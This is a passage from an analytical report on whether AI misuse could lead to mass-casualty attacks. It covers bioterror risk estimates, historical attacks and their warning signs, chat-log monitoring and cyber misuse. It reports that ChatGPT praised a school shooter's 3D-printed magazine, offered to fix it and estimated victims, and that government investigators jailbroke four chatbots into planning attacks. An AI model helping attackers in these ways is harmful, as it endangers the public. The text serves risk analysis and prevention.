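Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified one version of the argument, in which one to five people engineer a virus and start an epidemic. He estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of those would get past the practical obstacles, and how many would try in a given year. He compared a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning.

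| Group | People | Could make a virus: baseline | Could make a virus: with AI coaching | Would try each year: baseline | Would try each year: with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others with the means | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

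In the baseline, Righetti estimates about a 1% chance each year that someone both able and willing will attempt an attack, and a 0.15% chance of a resulting epidemic. AI coaching raises the chance of an epidemic to about 1%. It increases the number of people able to carry out such an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but increases the risk only sevenfold because most of the newly able people are less likely to try than the biologists.

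In these figures, very few people have both the skill and the wish to build a weapon. If the baseline rates applied to everyone in the table, skilled or not, two or three people a year would try, and almost all of them would be unable to succeed. That number is probably too high, since people are less inclined to start something they expect to fail at. As Righetti points out, a project that takes three months and has a 20% chance of success is more tempting than one that takes a year and has a 1% chance. If AI makes a weapon easier to build, it may therefore also lead more people to want to build one, which is presumably why two of the rates in the table double.

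These rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Past attempts to get biological weapons suggest that about one science graduate in 100 million would try each year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggests about ten times as many. Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and practised forecasters, whose answers for science graduates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. He suspects that some misread the question. Public records also miss plots. They contain about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

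Righetti's final estimate is correspondingly wide, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI coaching. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 0.6%, close to his own 1%, but they lacked data too, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. The calculation doesn't include the amount of fraud, and it is hard to see where it would fit.

### Whether skill is the obstacle

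According to Righetti, the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995, had money, scientists and the wish to kill, but its biological weapons failed. That failure supports the view that skill matters and suggests that a scientific education is not enough.

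Many violent groups would not want an epidemic even if they could start one. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, and a contagious disease could have killed their own supporters. The CSIS brief makes the same point about groups with a political cause, and describes cults and nihilists, who have no supporters to protect, as a greater concern. The FBI now classifies some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and want it to collapse. Karnofsky's argument therefore applies to a much smaller group than terrorists as a whole, though a few people would be enough to start an epidemic.

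Making a virus also takes patience. In a survey Righetti used, the median estimate was that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of work and a 7% chance after a year. Most people would give up early, but he calculates that 85% of the successes would come from those who kept going for at least six months. These are only forecasts, but they suggest that AI would matter most if it shortened the work enough for an impatient person to finish.

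It is less certain that AI can supply everything such a person lacks. According to the CSIS brief, recent assessments suggest that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, which is the kind of help Karnofsky had in mind. The brief also says that hands-on skill, equipment, materials and organisation remain major constraints, and that untrained attackers often fail through stress or incompetence.

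### Terrorists' preference for simple weapons

Terrorism scholars tend to doubt that AI will transform the threat, because terrorists are conservative about weapons. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to the CSIS brief. Terrorists usually adopt technology once it is cheap and widely available, as Islamic State did with social media. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They expect terrorists to use it mainly for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, and the least able attackers to become modestly more competent.

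This is a good description of organisations that need to survive, but it applies less to a lone attacker who expects to die, since he has no network to expose and no reputation to lose. A preference for familiar weapons also does little to limit deaths. The 11 September attackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack, and killed thousands.

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) agrees that many groups calibrate their violence instead of maximising it, but he thinks AI will give small groups cheap drones that choose their own targets. He thinks terrorists will adopt these drones sooner than armies in some settings because terrorists care less about hitting the wrong person, and he expects such attacks within a few years. Fishman acknowledges a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers. The drone swarm that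 a Russian team built with Claude shows that a small group can build the software, although that team had the relevant expertise.

Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (September 2026) that AI developers have focused on the threat of exotic weapons and neglected the likelier danger of deadlier conventional attacks. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (five deaths) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130). He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. If he is right, AI could help attackers cause mass harm without any new kind of weapon.

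Attackers have room to improve. Only about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States kill anyone, according to Righetti's figures from the Global Terrorism Database. Information is also easy to get. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtained viable plans for conventional attacks in under 12 hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

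But Brobst's comparison overstates the role of information. The Oklahoma City bomber had been a soldier, and the Paris attackers were a team that Islamic State had trained and directed. A chatbot can translate a weapons manual, but it can't recruit reliable accomplices or make them keep a secret. Conventional attacks also seem more likely to escalate steadily than to jump to mass harm. If AI made ordinary attackers more competent, we would expect more attacks that kill five or ten people before many that kill a hundred, and police would notice the smaller attacks.

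### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck as the truck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Nobody else died. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about making and setting off an explosive and about the laws on buying the materials, according to MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

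OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already on the internet, along with warnings, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) describes him as highly decorated, so he does not seem to be the novice in Karnofsky's argument. The answers may not have affected the result, since CBS News reported that officials did not know what had caused the explosion and thought it might have been the flash from his gun.

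In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. Chat records show that he had used an AI program, which the authorities did not name, to research how to make powerful explosions, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). The authorities also accused another man of helping to supply large amounts of chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done. Bartkus's motive is more worrying than the help the chatbot is known to have given. He opposed bringing people into the world, and Righetti lists that belief, anti-natalism, among those that could motivate an epidemic attack.

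Investigators in India describe a more organised group. According to the CSIS brief, their charge sheet on the November 2025 Delhi bombing reportedly accuses a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. The attack used a car bomb, so the accusation, even if true, does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

The fullest record is of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who on 10 February 2026 killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on a reporter's review of material from her chat history, says she had talked to ChatGPT since June 2025 about guns, home-made explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. ChatGPT complimented her on an ammunition magazine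 she had 3D-printed and offered to help when one of its parts kept failing. It also estimated how many people a gunman might hit in one of her scenarios.

OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 over scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities, but the company decided against it and found her second account only after the attack. Here a minor misuse came before a major one by the same person, as the step idea predicts. But the minor misuse was informative because she was writing about shooting people, and data on romance scams would not have helped anyone find her.

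By November 2026 a British public inquiry had heard of more than 30 such cases, involving eleven AI models and more than 70 deaths worldwide. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, which reports the testimony, gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its other details may also be wrong. If the totals are right, an average of just over two people died in each case. We can't tell from these totals how many of them would have lived if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

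OpenAI told the inquiry that it had referred more than 200 cases of credible and imminent attack planning to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody knows how many would have ended in violence. Still, conversations that reveal a wish to kill are a much more promising source of warnings than fraud, because nobody has to guess what the user wants.

The New Orleans truck attack of 1 January 2025, which killed 14 people and injured dozens, does not change the conclusion that AI misuse has not yet caused mass harm. The attacker owned a pair of Meta's AI-enabled glasses, but the FBI said he had used them to film the area beforehand, which he could have done with any camera.

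### Harm that exceeds intent

The harm a computer attack causes is often very different from the harm the attacker intended, but the motive objection depends on the two being roughly the same. In June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, with ransomware. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. The delay was one of several factors, but it means that an attack carried out for money contributed to a death. GTG-2002's operator took the same kind of risk when he broke into healthcare and emergency networks.

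WannaCry did far more damage for very little gain. In May 2017 this ransomware spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion, which would be more than $28,000 for every dollar of ransom.

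Six weeks later Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files, because its purpose was sabotage. It spread from Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers clearly meant to hurt Ukraine, but they either did not foresee how far the program would spread or did not care.

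Neither NotPetya nor WannaCry is known to have involved AI, so neither counts as AI misuse. But NotPetya did ten times the damage that our definition of mass harm requires, and on Cyence's estimate WannaCry did up to four times the threshold. The motive objection is therefore much stronger for deaths than for financial damage. Almost nobody who commits fraud or extortion wants to kill fifty people, and a ransomware attack would kill that many only if many patients were unlucky at the same time. But a greedy or reckless attacker can do a billion dollars of damage with a program that spreads beyond its target.

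A small incident is a useful warning of large financial harm when the attack could have spread widely, whatever the attacker wanted. A scam that takes $2,000 from one victim cannot spread. The ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software supplier only stole data, but someone with the same access and a self-spreading program might have done far more damage.

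## Warning signs before past mass-casualty attacks

A computer worm can do far more damage than its author planned, but people who kill dozens of others have usually meant to, and investigators can search their past for warnings. None of the attacks below involved AI. For each, we can ask whether a smaller event came first, whether anyone could see it, whether those who saw it understood it, and whether they could have told it apart from similar events that were not followed by an attack.

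### Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best example of small attacks leading to a large one. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in 1984 and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, largely from interviews and correspondence with former members, some of them on death row. The researchers warn that memories were faulty and that the head of the biological programme refused to talk to them.

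Aum Shinrikyo's violence escalated in stages. In September 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during training, and the cult's leaders secretly burned his body to protect its reputation. A few months later they strangled his friend, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. There was an Aum badge in the family's flat, but when the police visited the cult 16 days later, its leader, Shoko Asahara, had gone to Germany with several of the killers.

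Asahara then ran for parliament in February 1990 and won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. After this humiliating defeat, the cult began to target the public. Between March and July 1990, according to Danzig and colleagues, it made hundreds of tonnes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and released it 20 to 40 times. The targets included the parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and almost drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

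In 1993 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from a building in a residential part of Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the stench. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The samples contained a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. An earlier test might not have led to a prosecution, because Japan had no law against biological weapons, according to a 2001 commentary published by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions.

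By the end of 1993, Aum had tried dozens of times to poison large numbers of people. Someone who knew about these attempts would have had overwhelming evidence of what the cult wanted, but might also have concluded that it was too incompetent to be dangerous.

### From Matsumoto to the Tokyo subway

Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. They made their first small quantity of sarin, a nerve agent, in the summer of 1993. The cult twice tried to use sarin to kill the head of a rival religious group, and failed both times. In the second attempt, the cult's truck caught fire and the driver needed an antidote to survive.

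On 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were about to rule on a case involving the cult. The judges survived, but a light wind carried the gas into nearby homes. Eight people died, one of them years later. Danzig and colleagues report 200 injured, while the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives a figure of 140.

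The police first suspected a local man, himself a victim, because they had found weedkiller in his house. But the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) reports that within a month of the attack the Nagano police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to a company that Aum secretly owned. Another police force, investigating the Sakamoto family's disappearance, found a mention of sarin in a cult newsletter printed before the attack. In early October a detective disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables collected soil near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, where neighbours had complained of fumes. On 16 November 1994 the national police laboratory found residue from sarin in the soil.

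The discovery came four months before the subway attack. On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported it on its front page. In response, Aum's leaders destroyed most of their chemicals but kept some ingredients, and they placed a statue of the Buddha at the entrance to their sarin factory. The police planned a raid for 22 March, and the cult found out. On 20 March five members punctured bags of sarin on trains passing through Kasumigaseki, the station beside Tokyo's police headquarters.

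The attack killed thirteen people, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. The Public Security Intelligence Agency puts the injured at more than 5,800, the number of people who received benefit payments. Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred suffered serious physical injury, which is still several times the mass-harm threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Why the police waited

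The police could not arrest people for making nerve gas, because no Japanese law forbade it. They needed evidence of a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency, describes other obstacles. Senior officers feared that a raid on the factory would kill their men, and they needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. The National Police Agency also wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, but Aum had committed no known crime in the capital, so only three provincial forces had jurisdiction.

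Aum removed that last obstacle in February 1995, when its members kidnapped the manager of a Tokyo notary's office, who died in captivity. The kidnapping gave the Tokyo police a case and an offence to name on a search warrant. In interviews that the Cult Education Institute reposted in *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, Kakimi said he felt responsible for "our indecision".

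Japan's authorities had missed many earlier clues, and an academic at its National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that they had overlooked Aum's weapons programme for more than five years. From November 1994, the police had a clear warning in the form of sarin residue in the soil, but no agreed way of acting on it. Ordinary farms and factories do not leave this residue, so there was little chance of a false alarm.

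Police pressure affected Aum's weapons work, even when it concerned unrelated crimes. In October 1990 officers arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult assumed that a raid would follow and dismantled a chemical weapons plant that the police knew nothing about. It didn't restart its biological programme until 1992. The raid planned for March 1995 seems to have provoked the subway attack, but it also forced the cult to make its sarin in two days, and the product was only about half as strong as the sarin used at Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe that this rush reduced the number of victims and has led people to underestimate what Aum could have done.

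Danzig and colleagues conclude that a terrorist group's failures should not reassure anyone if the group keeps trying. Bleek agrees that failed attacks may foreshadow more successful ones, and suggests that a firm response to a group's first small crimes might prevent the larger ones. The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports both arguments, though Bleek says that few groups have been as peculiar. Danzig and colleagues, who had years to question the perpetrators, stress that judging the cult's aims and abilities at the time would have been much harder.

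### Four attacks with different histories

In September and October 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. The poisonings were a trial run for a plan to keep residents from voting in a county election that November. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. If we count only the hospital patients as seriously injured, the attack falls just short of mass harm.

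In August, before the restaurant poisonings, the group had carried out a smaller attack, giving contaminated water to two visiting county officials, one of whom needed hospital treatment. Nobody at the time treated his illness as evidence of a plot. Health officials didn't recognise the restaurant poisonings as an attack either. They suspected poor hygiene among the staff, which was a reasonable first guess because outbreaks of food poisoning are common and hardly ever deliberate. The truth came out about a year later, after the guru quarrelled with his deputies and publicly accused them, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

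The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed earlier attacks and plots. In February 1993 Ramzi Yousef and his accomplices set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. In December 1994 Yousef tested a small bomb on a Philippine airliner, killing one passenger. He was preparing to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific, but a fire in his Manila flat exposed the plan, known as Bojinka, in January 1995. One of his accomplices, a trained pilot, told interrogators about an idea for crashing a plane into CIA headquarters.

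Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, helped to plan Bojinka and escaped. According to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, he went to Osama bin Laden in 1996 with a proposal to use hijacked aircraft as weapons. American prosecutors had treated the earlier plots as crimes and won convictions, but the government was slow to see that one of the planners was still planning attacks and had found a much richer sponsor. Officials could not have predicted the scale of the September 11th attacks from earlier death tolls, since the first plot killed six people and the second killed one, while the 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000.

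In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, possibly in the United States. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, thinks senior officials discounted the warnings because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq.

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher in a government laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. No earlier, smaller attack by the same person is known. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had the training and the anthrax, so he didn't need the years of trial and error that Aum went through.

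Timothy McVeigh had not carried out an earlier attack when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, killing 168 people. He and his accomplice Terry Nichols had prepared by committing ordinary crimes. They stole explosives from a quarry in Kansas, and prosecutors said that Nichols robbed a gun dealer to help pay for the plot. The victims reported both crimes, but quarries and gun dealers also lose stock to thieves who aren't planning an attack. McVeigh's friend Michael Fortier had much better evidence because he knew the target, but he kept quiet. A court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison, partly for failing to warn anyone.

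### Sorting the cases

| Attack | Smaller attack first? | Did outsiders notice? | Did they understand it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Yes, on two officials | They noticed an illness | No |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Yes, dozens of failures and then Matsumoto | Not the early releases; Matsumoto, yes | Yes, four months before |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | No, only thefts | They noticed the thefts | No |
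| 11 September 2001 | Yes, in 1993 and 1994 | Yes | Only as separate crimes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | None known | – | – |

Aum Shinrikyo's attack on Matsumoto was a precursor to its larger attack on the Tokyo subway, and the police understood it before the larger attack. The poisoning of the Oregon officials and the plots before 11 September were also precursors, but the authorities misread them. No smaller attack preceded the anthrax letters or the Oklahoma City bombing.

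Five cases, three of them with a precursor, are a weak basis for a general rule. Even if they were a random sample of all such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a precursor would run from about 15% to 95%. But they were not chosen at random. They are famous, and investigators spent years looking into the attackers' pasts. We can say that some mass-casualty attacks follow smaller ones and others do not, but little about how often.

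In all three cases, the useful precursor was an earlier attempt by the same people or their close associates to hurt someone. These cases are examples of steps, in which an attacker with a violent aim becomes more capable. The lesser crimes, fraud and theft, were informative only to someone who already knew who had committed them and why.

We also can't use a list of attacks to estimate how often a small attack leads nowhere, because the list leaves out the groups that stopped. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who worked against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. It had far more money and territory than Aum, but its chemical weapons stayed crude. An analyst with Aum in mind could reasonably have expected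 either group to go on to a chemical massacre. American forces killed or captured many of the chlorine bombers, so some of these groups may have stopped because they were forced to.

### What lone attackers tell other people

People who attack alone have no organisation to leave a trail of smaller attacks, but they often tell other people about their extreme views or their intention to act, which researchers call *leakage*. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examines 119 people who carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone in the United States and Europe. Other people knew about the grievance behind the plot in 82% of cases and about the person's extremist ideology in 79%. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to do something violent.

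These percentages may be somewhat too high as a guide to future attackers, because the sample includes people whom the police stopped before they acted, and the police often learn of a plot because someone has talked. They could also be too low, because press reports and court files don't record every conversation. The later *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) similarly reports that others knew about the person's grievances, extreme ideology and wish to hurt people in 86.5% of cases.

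Changes in behaviour are a less dependable sign than talk. RUSI (2016), a British defence think-tank, found such changes in 34% of the lone attackers it studied, including 50% of the religiously inspired attackers and 15% of the right-wing ones. Personal background helps even less. Gill and his co-authors found no uniform profile. *The Base Rate Study* found that lone-actor terrorists were more likely than a general sample of 2,108 people to have criminal convictions, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job, but these traits also describe millions of people who will never attack anyone.

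An explicit warning doesn't help if the people who receive it are looking for the wrong thing. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* notes that the teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024 had a history of violence and had been referred three times to the government's programme for preventing extremism. The programme's staff were looking for an ideological motive, but he was obsessed with violence itself. A government review later found that officials had closed his case too early, partly because he had no clear ideology.

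### Signals and noise

Historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the standard account of this problem. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and the government had plenty of evidence that war was near, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised it. Wohlstetter called a clue that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it *noise*. She argued that the Americans had enough signals but could not pick them out. The warning looked obvious after the attack because everyone then knew which messages had mattered.

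In the preface to her book, Thomas Schelling wrote that people also overlook signals because they tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Bergen applies this idea to 11 September. The Oregon health officials were also facing something unfamiliar, since none of them had seen a deliberate poisoning on that scale.

Hindsight affects careful research too. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied a checklist of 18 warning signs, after the fact, to the life of the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history. They found 13 of them (72%). That is useful for training investigators. But to measure how well the checklist predicts violence, we would also need to know how many people with 13 signs never hurt anyone, and we can't learn that from a study of one attacker.

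The number of harmless people matters so much because attackers are extremely rare. The chance that a given warning is a true one is

P(attacker | warning) = true warnings / (true warnings + false warnings)

Suppose a population of 10 million adults includes 10 future attackers. If 64% of them tell someone, as in the study of 119 lone actors, and everyone who hears a threat reports it, the police would get about six true warnings. How useful those warnings are depends on how often the other 9,999,990 people say something similar in anger, as a joke or in fantasy.

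| Share of harmless people who say something similar | False warnings | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 in 5 |

If every attacker leaked instead of 64% of them, the figure in the middle row would improve only from about 1 in 160 to 1 in 100. Reducing the false warnings from 1,000 to 10 would improve it more than sixtyfold. A sign that hardly any harmless people show is therefore more useful than one that most attackers show. Anger and extreme opinions belong near the top of the table because many harmless people show them. A named target, a date and a purchased weapon belong near the bottom because few do, and even fewer would have sarin in their soil.

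False alarms also cause harm. In Matsumoto, a survivor of the attack became the main suspect. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent American politicians and scholars predicted after Aum's attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist group had done so on a scale close to what they expected. Specialists still argue about whether the fascination with Aum distracted the United States from simpler threats before 2001.

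The anthrax letters led to a far more harmful mistake. Officials took this small attack as a precursor of a larger one, but none followed. The letters seemed to President Bush to show that terrorists were beginning to use weapons of mass destruction, although the culprit was apparently an American government scientist. Bergen argues that fear of such terrorism, strengthened by the letters, helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003 in search of weapons that did not exist. By his figures, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

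### Chat logs as a new kind of leak

Someone planning an attack can now discuss it with a chatbot, which creates a written record on a company's servers. Friends and relatives may not want to believe what they hear, or may stay silent out of loyalty, as Fortier did, whereas a safety classifier can screen every conversation. But the classifier has much less information about the user than a friend would, and many people ask chatbots about violence because they are writing a novel or have just watched the news.

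When OpenAI closed the first account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, it did not alert the Canadian police because it judged that her messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. This strict test limits how many harmless people the police question, but it also excludes someone who is still fantasising eight months before an attack.

Police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. Neither the messages nor the visits would have justified an arrest, and many people who never become violent could have a similar record of one or the other. Together they were much more alarming, because few households would have both, but the company and the police each knew about only one.

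OpenAI changed its rules after the shooting. It told the Canadian government that it had broadened its criteria for contacting the police and would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new rules. It also said it would set up a direct line to the police and get better at spotting banned users who return. These statements come from OpenAI itself, which has good reason to regret its earlier decision not to report the account.

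At the rate OpenAI reported to the British inquiry for a single quarter, it would make over 800 referrals a year, far more than all the violent cases involving chatbots that the inquiry heard of. Most of the people referred would therefore probably not have attacked anyone, although the police may have prevented some attacks.

Such a ratio would not mean the system had failed. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a serious attack. A classifier that catches 80% of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 produces 40 true alarms and 50,000 false ones. If human reviewers keep three-quarters of the true alarms and dismiss 99.5% of the false ones, the police receive 30 true reports and 250 false ones. A police force can look into 280 people, and stopping even a few attacks might justify doing so. It could not look into 50,000, so the system depends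 more on the human review than on the classifier.

The reviewers can read only the conversations that reach them. OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account, and a user who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with any company. If careful attackers move to such models because they hear about police referrals, the remaining logs will come mostly from impulsive or inexperienced people and from the much larger number who never meant any harm.

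## Cyber misuse as an indicator for biological and chemical misuse

Chat logs can only provide warning of attackers who use a monitored chatbot. Some people hope to get a more general warning from AI-enabled cyber misuse, which they claim rises before biological or chemical misuse does and helps to forecast it.

If cyber misuse rose before biological misuse, the order alone would prove little, because with only two fields to compare, cyber had an even chance of rising first by coincidence. The growth of AI hacking would help with forecasting only if we could learn something from it that we couldn't learn from testing models on biology or from the history of biological attacks.

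Versions of this idea are common in the AI industry. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Financial Times article, reports a growing belief among executives and biosecurity experts that biology may be the next field to need securing after cybersecurity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the industry had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber". Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said in September 2026 that he expected biology to have its own version of the alarm over Mythos's hacking skills. He also thought a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society was possible within a year, most of which is still to come.

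### Shared models and safeguards

People planning cyber, biological or chemical attacks can use the same AI models, and training that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at biology. Both involve reading technical material, planning many steps and working out why a step failed. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's research on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic found that the newly trained model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the answers contained little about either subject. This suggests that both abilities depend heavily on general reasoning. However, Anthropic gave no figures, and it was complaining at the time about rivals who had copied its models.

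Biology can also advance through specialised models, and a count of cyberattacks would not measure this progress. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models of genetic sequences to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria.

Shared safeguards are a better reason to watch for cyber misuse. A stolen access key or a false identity gives access to the whole model, whatever the user wants to ask. Some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) also work on a wide range of requests. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company searches for these "universal" jailbreaks as part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse. But developers also add extra defences for biology. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry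 requests to an older model. A hacker who persuaded Fable to write malware would not have bypassed that defence.

The remaining argument is that cyber misuse is much more common, so a change shows up sooner. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking over about a year, or roughly 70 a month. Public records contain about one ricin incident in the United States every three years. Suppose AI tripled both rates overnight. Within a month, Anthropic would see about 210 hacking accounts instead of 70. Over three years, we would expect three ricin incidents instead of one, but there would still be a 42% chance of seeing two or fewer. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be an 8% chance of seeing three or more.

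Cyber misuse is a far more sensitive measure in that it responds quickly to changes in cyber risk. It is evidence about biological and chemical misuse only if the same factors drive both.

### Obstacles outside the computer

A model's output can itself be a cyberattack because a computer runs the code, but a person has to carry out biological instructions with living cells. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes this point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. It also requires knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which a textbook alone cannot teach.

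Feedback is also much slower in biology. The Russian group GTG-20006 could have its agents retest malware repeatedly, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells have died, and still not know why. Researchers measuring the danger face the same delay. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of the think-tank RAND pointed out that nobody can test the whole process, since that would mean having someone build a bioweapon.

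Biological and chemical attackers also need materials, which governments can restrict regardless of how AI develops. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If the rules work, biological misuse could become harder even in a year when AI hacking doubles.

The people involved are mostly different too, since few hackers want to kill anyone. Even groups that do want to kill may use AI for something simpler than biological weapons. According to University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times, militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for combat operations and to design explosive devices.

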